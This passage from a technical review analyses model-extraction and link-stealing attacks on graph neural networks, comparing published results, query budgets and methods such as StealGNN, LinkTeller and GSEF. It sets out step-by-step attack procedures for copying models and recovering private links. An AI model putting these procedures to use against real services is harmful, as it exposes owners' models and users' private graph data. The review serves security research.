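Zhuang and colleagues also ran StealGNN with the real node features, so that it generated only the links, to compare it with Wu and colleagues' attack. The figures they report appear to be accuracies, because those for the earlier attack are close to the accuracies Wu and colleagues published for Attack-1.

| Dataset | Wu and colleagues | StealGNN, real features and invented links | StealGNN, everything invented |
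|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.3% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Pubmed | 75.2% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| A-Computers | 69.7% | 72.4% | 70.2% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 57.5% | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The last column comes from the main results for GCN targets, using scheme III with a learned matrix. The paper doesn't name the target model for the comparison, so the columns may not match exactly.

StealGNN was 2 to 4 points more accurate than the earlier attack, but this doesn't mean it infers links better, because it submits its own links, while an Attack-1 attacker has to guess the ones the service used. StealGNN's surrogates were also larger in the two papers' original experiments, with 256 hidden values instead of 16, and Zhuang and colleagues found that surrogates with 16 did much worse.

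More surprisingly, real features hardly helped StealGNN. On Cora and Pubmed, its accuracy with invented features was already as high as the target's, so there was little room to improve. That doesn't explain the result on OGB-Arxiv, where the target reached 66.8% and the attack did slightly worse with real features than with invented ones. This may be because an attacker who invents features can query new nodes in every round, while one who uses real features is limited to the nodes it has.

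### Why might isolated nodes be enough?

Self-loops may succeed on Cora because a GCN uses the same weights for a node and its neighbours. An isolated node could then reveal those weights, even though GNNs are supposed to learn from links. Zhuang and colleagues don't give this explanation.

In the toy network from the first section, the attacker couldn't find the weight w because it didn't know the node's neighbours. If it can invent an isolated node with value 1, the average is 1, so the score equals w.

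The same holds for a full two-layer GCN. Its scores before the softmax are

scores = Â · g(Â · X), where g(x) = ReLU(x · W⁽⁰⁾) · W⁽¹⁾

The function g acts on one row at a time and doesn't involve links. For an isolated node, Â is 1, so the score is g(x). An attacker who knew g for every possible input could calculate the target's scores on any graph by averaging the features, applying g and averaging again.

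Hard labels reveal less than scores. Suppose there are two classes, each node has one feature, and the target predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Compare two versions of g:

- Version A returns x.
- Version B returns x when x is positive and 5x when it is negative.

Versions A and B agree on the label of every isolated node. But suppose the final step averages two nodes whose values are 2 and −1 in version A, and 2 and −5 in version B. Version A gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and version B gives (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5, so the labels differ. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore use isolated nodes to learn where g changes sign, but not how strongly each node counts in an average. Links can still give that attacker some additional information.

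Isolated nodes reveal less about other architectures. A GAT gives each neighbour an attention weight, and a node's attention weights add up to 1. If a node's only link is to itself, that weight is always 1, so isolated nodes reveal nothing about what the network has learned about attention. GraphSAGE has separate weights for a node and its neighbours, as in the earlier regression formula y = w₁·x + w₂·m. With a self-loop, the node is its own neighbour, so m = x and y = (w₁ + w₂)·x. If the true weights are 1 and 2, the attacker learns only that they add up to 3.

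If this explanation is right, adding links should help little against a GCN and more against GAT and GraphSAGE. It should also help more on dense graphs, where neighbours have more influence. The table shows how many points of fidelity the attack gained by using a learned matrix instead of self-loops, averaged over the three schemes.

| Target | Cora | Pubmed | A-Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
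| GCN | +0.5 | +5.1 | +1.0 | −1.3 |
| GAT | +0.9 | +0.2 | +6.2 | −0.3 |
| GraphSAGE | +0.2 | +0.8 | +5.4 | −1.4 |

A-Computers fits the prediction well. It is also by far the densest of the four graphs, with about 37 links per node, compared with 4 in Cora.

The Pubmed results contradict the shared-weights argument. Links helped against the GCN and hardly at all against the other two targets, even though the GCN target and the surrogate both had two layers and 256 hidden values, which should be the easiest case for isolated nodes. Most of the gain came from schemes I and II, where links added 6 and 8 points. Under scheme III, links added only 0.5 points, and self-loops alone reached 94.5%. Isolated nodes can therefore carry enough information to copy this GCN, but the first two schemes seem to have been bad at finding useful ones, and the shared-weights argument doesn't explain why.

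On Cora, links made little difference for any architecture, so shared weights can't be the main reason. Homophily may be the main reason, because when m is close to x, knowing w₁ + w₂ is almost as good as knowing both weights. The calculation above suggests another reason for the cosine graphs, which may have had almost no links on Cora.

The number of neighbours probably explains more of the difference between Cora and A-Computers than homophily does, since Zhao and colleagues report similar homophily for the two, 0.81 and 0.78. When a node has 37 neighbours, its own features are only a small part of the average, so the target mostly works with features averaged over many products. Isolated nodes have no neighbours to average over, so their inputs look quite different.

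*Dagger* provides some independent evidence, from real features, of how targets classify isolated nodes. On Cora and Pubmed, adding the few available links around a node didn't reliably improve the target's labels, and sometimes made them worse. On the Amazon graph, two architectures gave the same label to as few as 51% of isolated nodes, but agreement rose as the researchers added more of the graph. A GAT queried with only the links among a 5% sample of that graph predicted its most common class 70 times as often as its rarest. A surrogate trained on these predictions would learn little about the rarer classes, which could explain much of the gap for GAT on A-Computers without invoking hidden attention weights.

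The gap also doesn't appear in every version of the experiment. Zhuang and colleagues repeated the attacks in what they call the transductive scenario. On A-Computers, fidelity to a GAT target under scheme I was 91.0% with self-loops and 91.4% with a learned matrix. Even random graphs reached 83%, up from 52%. A transductive model doesn't accept new nodes, so it is unclear how the attacker could submit invented graphs. Presumably, the targets had access to the whole graph during training but still accepted new graphs. In any case, the results suggest that how the owner trains the target can matter more than whether the attacker's graphs have links.

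### How data-free is the attack?

Besides the number of features, a StealGNN attacker needs to know how many classes to give the surrogate. A service might publish its list of classes. Otherwise, the attacker can count the different labels it receives, though it will miss any class that the service never assigns to an invented node.

The attacker also has to choose settings without real data to test them on. Zhuang and colleagues picked a GCN surrogate with two layers and 256 hidden values because it did well across their datasets, and set the threshold to 0.1 after seeing how it affected accuracy. An attacker with no labelled nodes couldn't make these comparisons. It could measure agreement with the target on other invented graphs, but high agreement there doesn't guarantee the same on real ones.

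The attacker will also need real data to use the copy. A bank that stole a fraud detector could run it on its own transactions, but an attacker without links would have to infer them, as they would after a Type II attack.

### Do later studies confirm the results?

Attempts to reuse StealGNN have had mixed results. *Dagger* reports that the original data-free version suffered from "prediction collapse", and replaces the invented graphs with real ones in its experiments. Even with real graphs, fidelity on Cora was only 30% to 52%, though the attacker had just 135 papers to query.

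The same paper tests a simpler attack with random links. The attack takes feature rows from the real dataset, adds a little noise, and puts the nodes in groups, with more links within groups than between them. On Cora, fidelity was between 26% and 30%. For three of the four targets, the surrogate's accuracy was exactly 26.57% and its macro F1 score, an average that gives each class equal weight, was 6%. With seven classes, a model that puts every node in the same class would get these scores. This is probably because the random links averaged away the differences between nodes, so the target itself gave nearly all of them the same label.

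StealGNN's untrained generator did far better on Cora, with a fidelity of 74% to 82%. The results don't contradict each other, because the attacks differ in their features, links and number of queries. "Random graph" can therefore mean different baselines, and an attack's apparent advantage depends on which one researchers choose.

Zhao and colleagues are more positive. They built three variants of StealGNN that don't use the target's gradients. One learns from probabilities, one from hard labels, and one from hard labels with two surrogates and a penalty when they disagree. They found that, on most of their ten graphs, these variants were competitive with attacks that use real data. On Computers, their version of the Amazon graph, the two-surrogate variant reached 82% fidelity at the largest query budget. The hard-label variant with one surrogate reached only 28%, and varied by 20 points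 between runs.

However, real features and links were available in the tests that produced those figures for Computers. They were also available in the comparison on the three larger or less homophilic graphs, where the variants usually came within 5 points of the best attacks. These results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who has no real graph data.

Other recent papers again study attackers who have some real data. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, extraction worked well both with partly invented features and with unrelated public graphs. One surrogate trained on public graphs had nearly the same accuracy as the target on tasks it had no further training for. If public graphs work this well, attackers may rarely need to invent one. *Dagger* rules out invented data, arguing that it is easier to detect.

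### Molecules and other whole graphs

Many GNNs classify whole graphs instead of single nodes. For example, a model might take a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links, and predict whether it causes mutations. The client normally supplies the entire graph, so an attacker posing as a client knows all the links in each graph it submits.

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* tests such attacks to evaluate a defence. The attacker uses KnockoffNet, which queries the target with data from a different source than the target's training set. The table shows the accuracy of undefended targets and their copies when the target returned probabilities. GIUNET and GIC are more elaborate GNN designs.

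| Dataset | Target | GraphSAGE copy | GIUNET copy | GIC copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 94.5% | 76.5% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 84.5% | 63.5% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 66.3% | 56.1% | 68.5% | 60.9% |

The best copy came within 3 points of the target on both sets of molecules and beat it on ENZYMES. The surrogate's architecture mattered much more than Shen and colleagues found for node classification, making a difference of 17 points on MUTAG. When the target returned hard labels, the copies were 2 to 7 points less accurate, even though the attacker could send twice as many queries. The paper doesn't report fidelity, so these results show how useful the copies would be to a thief but not how well they reproduce the target's mistakes.

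The results for OGB-MolHIV, a set of about 41,000 molecules, are harder to interpret. The copy scored 79% and the undefended target 72%. A copy can outperform its target, but a gap this large suggests that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

One experiment on MUTAG comes closer to StealGNN. The attacker trained a generator to produce graphs with the same structural statistics as the target's data, such as how many links nodes tend to have. Without a defence, these graphs worked about as well as ordinary queries, giving the copy 78% accuracy compared with 77%. The attack wasn't data-free, though, because the attacker had to know what the real graphs looked like.

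An attacker also has less reason to invent graphs of molecules. Public databases list many real compounds with their bonds, and a service could easily reject a query that breaks the rules of chemistry, such as a set of atoms with no bonds between them. Data-free extraction would be more useful against models of private graphs with no public equivalent, such as companies' internal networks, but the molecule and protein datasets don't cover that case.

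## Can the target's own answers reveal the real links?

Links inferred from features look plausible but may not be the ones the target uses. Link stealing tries to recover the real links from the target's answers. The attacker picks two nodes from the target's training graph and compares the answers for them to decide whether they are linked. He, Jia and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*.

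### Linked nodes get similar answers

Message passing mixes the features of linked nodes, so their posteriors tend to be similar. In the extreme case, a GCN gives identical posteriors to two nodes whose only links are to each other, whatever their features, because it averages the same two sets of features for both.

Suppose a target with three classes returns these posteriors:

| Paper | Posterior |
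|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |

The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It is 0.02 between A and B and 0.67 between A and C, so the attacker would guess that A and B are linked and that A and C are not.

He et al. attacked two-layer GCNs trained on three citation graphs and five chemical ones. The service held the graph, so the attacker only had to name a node to get a posterior based on its real links. They measured the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

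With posteriors alone, the best of eight distance measures reached an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. An attacker who also had a graph from elsewhere could train a classifier to recognise linked pairs, which raised the AUC to 0.965 on Citeseer and 0.747 on ENZYMES.

Linked nodes often have similar features, so similar posteriors don't prove that the target revealed anything. On all five chemical graphs and one of the citation graphs, comparing the features worked better than comparing the posteriors. He and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network on the features and subtracted the distance between its posteriors from the distance between the target's. If the ordinary network put nodes A and B 0.30 apart and the target put them 0.02 apart, a link would explain the difference well. But this subtraction was not the best method on any of the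 eight datasets.

### Can an attacker steal links without knowing any neighbours?

An inductive model that takes its graph from the client is harder to attack, because its answers don't automatically reflect the real links. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, tested what they call a 0-hop query, in which the attacker submits a node's features with a link only to itself. The attack has four steps:

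1. Train a shadow model, a stand-in for the target, on a shadow graph with known links and class labels.
2. Query the shadow model about equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Combine the two posteriors in ways that don't depend on their order, such as multiplying them entry by entry or taking the differences.
3. Train a classifier to tell linked pairs from unlinked ones.
4. Query the target once about each node of interest and apply the classifier.

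The attacker knows none of the target's links but needs real links from another graph, the shadow graph. In the main experiments, the shadow graph was the other half of the same dataset. The table shows the AUC when the target and shadow models were both GraphSAGE networks. LastFM is a social network of music listeners, and Photo and Computers are Amazon product graphs.

| Dataset | Features alone | 0-hop posteriors alone | Both |
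|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.748 | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| Pubmed | 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
| DBLP | 0.692 | 0.781 | 0.834 |
| Photo | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| Computers | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.869 |
| LastFM | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

Posteriors alone scored higher than features alone on four datasets, clearly lower on Pubmed and slightly lower on Computers. Using both always scored 1 to 5 points higher than the better of the two alone. Letting the attacker submit each node's other direct neighbours changed the posterior-only scores by at most 4 points.

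These results are surprising because no real link can directly affect the answer to a 0-hop query. The target would give the same answer for any new node with the same features. Wu, He and colleagues suggest that training strengthens the model's memory of some links. They found that attacks using posteriors also worked on pairs of linked nodes with dissimilar features, which an attacker comparing features tends to miss.

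However, a posterior also shows which class a node probably belongs to, and in a homophilic graph that is a strong clue. Suppose an attacker knows every node's class and nothing else, and ranks same-class pairs above all others. If a share h of links and a share p of unlinked pairs join nodes of the same class, and ties count as half, then

AUC = (1 + h − p) / 2

With h = 0.81, as in Cora, and seven classes of equal size, p is about 0.14 and the AUC is 0.83. This is close to the 0-hop score for Cora, even though the calculation assumes no memory of any link. The hard-label results also suggest that such scores don't require memorized links. When the target returned only the predicted class, the posterior-only attacks' scores fell by at most 5.8% on DBLP and Pubmed and barely changed on the other four datasets.

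An attacker with a shadow model can also get class predictions without querying the target, by running the shadow model on the target's nodes. None of the paper's three baselines does this, so it is unclear how much of the advantage over features comes from the target's answers.

D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Lethe*, a benchmark of methods for removing the influence of chosen links from a trained GNN. They removed 5% of the links from a graph, trained a new GCN without them and ran link stealing on the missing links. On DBLP, the AUC was 0.729 for the new model and 0.733 for the original. On a large citation graph, it was 0.833 for both. On Computers and Flickr, it was higher for the new model. The removed links came from well-connected parts of the graph, where the remaining links may make them easy to guess. Even so, the results show that link stealing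 can score well on links the model was never trained on.

LinkTeller, an earlier attack, tests for links more directly. The attacker changes one node's features and checks whether the target's answer for another node changes. In the toy network from the first section, changing the neighbour's value from −2 to −4 lowers the node's average from −0.5 to −1.5, whereas changing an unconnected node has no effect. In a two-layer network, neighbours of neighbours also have an effect. The attack works only if the service adds the real links itself and, as Wu, He and colleagues point out, accepts repeated queries about the same nodes.

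### Explanations can reveal more than predictions

Some services might return an explanation with each prediction. A feature explanation scores each feature by how much it mattered to the prediction. Olatunji, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, consider a service that holds the links and returns these scores to a client who knows only the features. They argue that a GNN tends to give linked nodes the same label, which leads to similar explanations.

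Their simplest attack, ExplainSim, needs only the explanations and ranks pairs by cosine similarity. A larger attack, GSEF, also needs the node features and some class labels. It builds on SLAPS, the structure-learning method that adds a denoising task:

1. Create two tables with an adjustable number for every pair of nodes. Fill one with the cosine similarities of the features and the other with those of the explanations.
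2. Add the tables and cap each entry at 1, so that it can serve as the probability of a link.
3. Draw a graph from these probabilities.
4. Corrupt 20% of the feature and explanation values, and train networks to restore them using the graph.
5. Train a GCN on the same graph to predict the class labels.
6. Adjust the tables to reduce the combined error of these tasks, and repeat from step 2.

The table shows the AUC on Cora, CoraML (another citation graph) and a network of Bitcoin traders. Gradient explanations measure how the prediction would change if each feature changed slightly. Zorro looks for a small set of features that preserves the prediction when random noise replaces the rest. GNNExplainer learns a weight for each feature.

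| Attack | Cora | CoraML | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.535 |
| He and colleagues' attack, features and posteriors | 0.795 | 0.725 | 0.532 |
| SLAPS, features and labels | 0.736 | 0.649 | 0.597 |
| ExplainSim, gradient explanations | 0.984 | 0.890 | 0.681 |
| GSEF, gradient explanations | 0.948 | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| GSEF, Zorro explanations | 0.884 | 0.776 | 0.537 |
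| GSEF, GNNExplainer explanations | 0.762 | 0.700 | 0.590 |

Gradient explanations revealed far more about the links than posteriors did. In this test, posteriors added almost nothing to a simple comparison of node features. On Cora, comparing features alone even beat GSEF. All the attacks did worse on the Bitcoin network, where each node has only eight features and the links have little to do with them.

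A service may have little reason to return gradient explanations, though. When Olatunji and colleagues kept the features that an explanation marked as important and replaced the others with noise, the Cora target repeated its original prediction only 23% of the time with gradient explanations, compared with 89% with Zorro explanations. If a service chose its explanations for quality, an attacker would probably recover fewer links.

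With gradient explanations for only 30% of Cora's papers, GSEF still reached an AUC of 0.916 for the links among them. Replacing the true labels with the target's predictions lowered its score from 0.948 to 0.927 on Cora, but from 0.700 to 0.500 on Bitcoin, which is no better than guessing.

### Why a high score may not give a usable graph

These studies tested their attacks on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, but in a real graph, unlinked pairs are far more common. A graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 links has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, of which 497,500 are unlinked. If an attack wrongly accepts 1% of the unlinked pairs, it adds 4,975 false links. The table assumes that the attack also finds every real link.

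| Unlinked pairs wrongly accepted | False links | Share of accepted links that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | about 134,000 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 4,975 | 29% |
| 0.1% | about 500 | 80% |
| 0.01% | about 50 | 98% |

The 27% comes from an experiment by He and colleagues. To classify pairs without known links, they used clustering to split them by distance into a near group and a far group. On Citeseer, the near group contained 99.1% of the linked pairs, and 78.8% of the pairs in that group were linked. For every 1,000 linked and 1,000 unlinked pairs, the attack therefore accepted 991 real links and about 267 false ones. That is a good result on a balanced test, but at the same error rate, the attack would accept far more false links than real ones in the 1,000-node graph.

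An AUC of 0.96 can also hide this problem. It means that, on average, 4% of the unlinked pairs rank above a real link, which is 19,900 pairs in the example. Some links may still rank at the very top, so an attacker who knew roughly how many links to expect could keep only the closest 2,000 pairs. The AUC doesn't show how many of those would be real.

He and colleagues' results for Pubmed suggest that the top of the ranking can be poor. The AUC was 0.608 among pairs whose posteriors were less than 0.01 apart, and 0.407, worse than guessing, among pairs between 0.02 and 0.03 apart. They conclude that the attack works better on closer pairs, but even the closest group was not much better than chance, and an attacker using a strict cutoff has to choose from that group. This is hard because papers on the same subject can have similar posteriors without being linked. If paper D, which is not linked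 to A, has the posterior (0.72, 0.18, 0.10), its distance from A is less than 0.001, much smaller than the distance between A and B.

Later attacks try to avoid the cutoff. *DM4Steal* (2024) trains a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for making images, to produce whole graphs, partly because a badly chosen cutoff makes link stealing unstable. A generated graph could have a realistic number of links without having the right ones.

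### Would stolen links make a better copy?

Wu and colleagues, who developed Attack-1, suggest that an attacker could obtain the links with graph reconstruction methods, and cite He and colleagues' attack, but they don't test the idea. A brief literature search found no published attack that uses stolen links in model extraction and measures the gain in fidelity.

The closest experiment is by Olatunji and colleagues, whose GSEF attack trains a GCN on the recovered graph. They measured how accurately the GCN classified nodes, but not how often it agreed with the target. In the main experiments they also trained the GCN on true labels, which makes it a competing model more than a copy. When they used the target's predictions as labels, they reported only how well the attack recovered links. On the Bitcoin dataset, the GCN's accuracy was usually high even though link recovery was poor, so accuracy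 is weak evidence that the recovered links were real.

In extraction research, *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) instead trains a surrogate to match the importance rankings in the target's explanations, without first recovering the links.

In Wu and colleagues' results for Cora, using the real links among the queried papers instead of inferred ones raised fidelity by about 4 points, so perfect link stealing might add about as much. But the roughly 680 queried papers form about 230,000 pairs, of which only about 340 are linked, so wrongly accepting 1% of the unlinked pairs would add nearly 2,300 false links. Many of these would join papers of the same class, which might limit the damage, but the methods that infer links already produce graphs with many such links.

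The target may not depend heavily on individual links either. When D'Angelo and colleagues removed half of the links before training, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 82.3% on DBLP and from 91.0% to 88.1% on Photo. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the models trained with and without those links made the same mistakes, so the effect on fidelity could be larger.

Attack-1 also receives only hard labels, which show which nodes share a class but reveal little else about links. If the target returned posteriors, the attacker could reuse the answers it collected for extraction to infer links. An attacker with a shadow graph for training a link classifier could instead train a surrogate directly on that graph, as in Attack-3.

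Stolen links are less useful when the client supplies the graph, because the attacker already knows which links produced each answer. Real links could still make the queries more realistic, but a 0-hop attack tries to recover links in the target's training graph, which may not include the attacker's nodes. Combining link stealing with model extraction therefore makes most sense when the server holds the graph. A direct test would train three surrogates on the same posteriors from such a target, one each with inferred, stolen and real links, and compare their fidelity.

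## How many queries does a missing graph cost?

Inferring links from features adds no queries, because the attacker does it on their own computer. Inventing a whole graph requires far more labels from the target. To copy a model trained on Cora, StealGNN needs labels for at least 25,000 invented nodes, while Attack-1 needs them for about 677 real ones. Published budgets are hard to compare because papers count different things.

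### Nodes, graphs or calls?

Wu et al. and Shen et al. state their query budgets as a share of the nodes. Zhuang et al. allow 100 queries, each of which covers at least one graph of 250 nodes. Podhajski et al. count individual node predictions.

The table converts these budgets to labelled nodes. Every answer about a node counts as one label, even if it is a posterior or answers a repeated query. The third column shows the arithmetic, which doesn't come from the papers.

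| Attack | Published budget | Conversion (arithmetic) | Labelled nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFazio and Ramesh, patch of 48 Cora papers | 5 altered versions per class | 5 × 7 classes × 48 | 1,680 | known |
| Wu and colleagues, Attack-1, Cora | 25% of nodes | 0.25 × 2,708 | 677 | inferred |
| Wu and colleagues, Attack-1, Pubmed | 25% of nodes | 0.25 × 19,717 | 4,929 | inferred |
| Shen and colleagues, Type II, Pubmed | 30% of nodes | 0.3 × 19,717 | 5,915 | inferred |
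| Zhuang and colleagues, StealGNN, any dataset | 100 queries | 100 × 250 | at least 25,000 | invented |
| Podhajski and colleagues, Cora | 10 nodes | none needed | 10 | known |

Counting calls instead of labelled nodes could reverse the order. If a service labels every node in a submitted graph, StealGNN can collect 25,000 labels in 100 calls. An Attack-1 attacker who has to ask about each node separately makes 677 calls. On Pubmed, Type II could take from one call to 5,915, depending on whether the attacker submits the whole query graph or each node's neighbourhood separately. A limit on calls would barely affect StealGNN, so a provider worried about that attack should limit the number of labelled nodes.

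### How often does StealGNN query its target?

The 25,000 figure is a minimum. Zhuang and colleagues write that each of the 100 queries consists of two generator updates and five surrogate updates, and in their pseudocode the attacker generates a graph at every update. The pseudocode doesn't show when the attacker calls the target, so the total depends on the training scheme and on how often the attacker draws new random numbers.

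- In scheme I, each generator update needs labels for the current graph and for two slightly shifted versions. Two updates take six graphs.
- In scheme II, each generator update needs labels for one graph, because the measure of disagreement includes the target's labels. Two updates take two graphs.
- In scheme III, the generator learns from the disagreement between two surrogates, so its updates need no labels from the target.

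The five surrogate updates then take five graphs if the attacker draws new random numbers each time. If it keeps the same numbers for the whole round, the generator produces the same graph five times and one set of labels is enough. Multiplying by 250 nodes and 100 rounds gives these totals:

| Scheme | Same random numbers throughout a round | New random numbers at each update |
|---|---|---|
| I | 7 graphs per round, 175,000 labels | 11 graphs per round, 275,000 labels |
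| II | 3 graphs per round, 75,000 labels | 7 graphs per round, 175,000 labels |
| III | 1 graph per round, 25,000 labels | 5 graphs per round, 125,000 labels |

Podhajski and colleagues put StealGNN's budget at 25,000 query nodes, which matches only the case that needs the fewest. Even that is ten times the 2,485 nodes in the version of Cora that Zhuang and colleagues used. Zhuang and colleagues recommend scheme II for attackers with limited query access, but by this count scheme III needs fewer labels.

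An attacker could use fewer queries by generating smaller graphs. Zhuang and colleagues report satisfactory accuracy on Cora and Pubmed with 50 nodes per graph, and using that size would cut every total in the table to a fifth.

### Which steps need the target?

*Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (the contrastive attack mentioned earlier) infers missing links with IDGL, as Type II does. Since this step doesn't query the target, Type I and Type II attackers send the same number of query nodes, 1,269 for Citeseer. LDS adds no queries in Attack-1 either, because it reuses the labels collected for the surrogate.

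Wrong links can still cost fidelity that more queries won't restore, as in the earlier regression example.

Some other ways of dealing with missing links do need extra queries. An attacker who supplies the graph could keep revising its links as the surrogate improves, but would have to query the nodes again after each revision. Ten revisions for the 1,269 Citeseer papers would take 12,690 more labels.

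Testing for real links can require even more answers from the model. To test every pair among 677 Cora papers, a LinkTeller attacker would need answers for all 677 papers at the start and again after changing each paper's features. That is 678 sets of 677 answers, or about 459,000 in total.

### How does fidelity change with the budget?

The first few hundred answers raise fidelity much more than later ones. For DeFazio and Ramesh's patch of 48 Cora papers, going from 336 answers to 1,680 raised fidelity by 15 points. A further 20-fold increase, to 33,600, added only one point.

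Podhajski and colleagues tested the older attacks with very few queries. They adapted Wu and colleagues' method by giving the attacker all the real links and letting it query ten randomly chosen papers. Fidelity on Cora was 46%. In Wu and colleagues' original experiments, Attack-0 reached 90% with known links and about 677 papers.

They also limited Shen and colleagues' attack to 100 nodes with known links. Fidelity was 86% on Amazon Photo and 92% on Coauthor Physics, compared with 92% and 97% in the original experiments, where the attacker queried 30% of each graph. The two sets of experiments used different network designs and types of answer, so the differences in fidelity are only a rough guide to the effect of the budget.

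### Getting more from each answer

An attacker has to limit its queries to the target but can run its own surrogate as often as it likes. The contrastive attack takes advantage of this:

1. Query the target once about each node and store the answers.
2. Alter the query graph by hiding some features and changing some links.
3. Run the surrogate on the altered graph.
4. Adjust the surrogate so that its output for each node resembles the target's stored answer for that node and differs from the outputs for other nodes.
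5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new alterations, without contacting the target again.
6. Freeze the surrogate and train a small classifier on its outputs, using the query nodes' true class labels.

Shen and colleagues' loss only compares the two models' outputs for the same node. The contrastive loss for node i also involves the other nodes:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(tᵢ, sᵢ)) / ( Σₖ exp(cos(tᵢ, sₖ)) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(cos(sᵢ, sₖ)) ) ]

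Here tᵢ is the target's answer for node i and sᵢ is the surrogate's output, both converted by a small extra network to vectors of the same kind. The full method averages this loss with the loss computed when t and s are swapped.

Suppose there are two nodes, and the cosine is 0.9 between t₁ and s₁, 0.1 between t₁ and s₂, and 0.2 between s₁ and s₂. The loss for node 1 is then 0.67. If the surrogate gave both nodes nearly the same output, so that all three cosines were 0.9, the loss would rise to 1.10. A loss that only compared t₁ with s₁ would not change.

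The alterations follow a rule from spectral graph theory, which describes a graph as a combination of patterns. Linked nodes have similar values in low-frequency patterns and sharply different values in high-frequency ones. For two linked nodes, these patterns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), respectively. The attack changes the high-frequency patterns more than the low-frequency ones, so the graph keeps its broad groups while the details vary. It also hides features with probability 0.5 and drops links with probability 0.1.

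The main claim about query savings comes from Citeseer, with a GIN target. When the target returned posteriors or embeddings, the contrastive attack matched or beat the best of Shen and colleagues' surrogates with about 635 query nodes instead of 1,269. When it returned t-SNE projections, some surrogates needed nearly the full 1,269.

The study also compared the two attacks at the same budget, with and without known links. The table shows fidelity for GIN targets that returned posteriors, averaged over three surrogate designs. In every case, the attacker queried 30% of the nodes.

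| Dataset | Shen and colleagues, known links | Shen and colleagues, inferred links | Contrastive, known links | Contrastive, inferred links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 79.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% | 81.1% |
| Pubmed | 91.1% | 81.2% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Citeseer | 79.3% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| Amazon Photo | 77.7% | 75.1% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| Coauthor Physics | 91.2% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| ACM | 76.5% | 94.9% | 92.5% | 91.7% |

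Missing links lowered the contrastive attack's fidelity by 1 to 3 points on five datasets and raised it by 2 points on Citeseer. But the attack's advantage over the older one was smaller when the links were missing. With known links, it had higher fidelity in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and surrogate, and the average gain was 5.5 points. With inferred links, it had higher fidelity in only 8, and the average gain was 2.1 points.

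When links are missing, the paper reports identical ACM figures for the contrastive attack with posteriors and with t-SNE projections. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the ACM results need particular caution.

The advantage also depends on the target. Against GAT targets with known links, the contrastive attack's fidelity was 1.5 to 6 points lower than the older attack's on DBLP, Pubmed, Citeseer and Amazon Photo, whichever surrogate it used. Accuracy was about the same. Fidelity may be lower because the final classifier learns from true labels, which can make a surrogate more accurate without making it repeat the target's mistakes. Saving half the queries on Citeseer is therefore good evidence for the target tested there, but not for GNNs in general.

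The same study found that Shen and colleagues' published code draws test nodes from the whole dataset, including nodes used for training or queries. The study repeated the older attack with training, query and test nodes kept separate. For a GraphSAGE surrogate of a GIN target on Amazon Photo, Type II fidelity was 59%, compared with 77% in the original paper. On Citeseer, it fell by only 1 point. The overlap may explain some of the drop on Amazon Photo, but the much smaller drop on Citeseer suggests that other details matter too.

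### Building most of the copy before the first query

The later attack by Podhajski and colleagues divides the surrogate into an encoder, which turns each node's features and links into an embedding, and a classifier, which turns the embedding into a class. Only the classifier learns from the target's answers, which can be hard labels. The attack has four steps:

1. Build an encoder without contacting the target.
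2. Use it to compute an embedding for every node the attacker holds.
3. Choose a few nodes and query the target about them.
4. Train the classifier on the returned labels, leaving the encoder unchanged.

To attack an inductive model, the attacker uses a GCN with random weights as the encoder and never trains it. This works because the GCN still averages each node's features with its neighbours'. The random weights mix these averaged features but keep much of their information, which the classifier can learn to use. In earlier research on the Reddit dataset, a classifier reached 93.3% accuracy with a random encoder and 94.0% with a trained one.

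On Cora, the same comparison gave 69.3% and 82.3%. For transductive targets, Podhajski and colleagues therefore train the encoder by self-supervision on all the nodes and links the attacker has, without class labels.

The next table shows fidelity when each attacker could get labels for only 100 nodes. The targets were GraphSAGE networks and the surrogates were GCNs. CS is a co-author graph, and WikiCS is a graph of linked Wikipedia articles.

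| Attack | Reddit | CS | Physics | Photo | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole surrogate trained on random nodes | 47.0% | 74.5% | 91.1% | 83.3% | 71.0% |
| Random encoder, random nodes | 77.0% | 74.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 71.4% |
| Random encoder, chosen nodes | 82.7% | 79.2% | 92.7% | 89.8% | 73.6% |
| Shen and colleagues, with embeddings | 77.0% | 78.7% | 91.6% | 86.3% | 81.0% |
| Contrastive attack, with embeddings | 79.5% | 78.1% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 70.0% |
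| StealGNN | 19.5% | 27.1% | 54.9% | 24.9% | 40.8% |

The new attack had the highest fidelity on four of the five datasets, although the two attacks that used embeddings received more information per query. On WikiCS, Shen and colleagues' attack was 7 points better. StealGNN did badly, but it had at most 1/250 of its usual budget.

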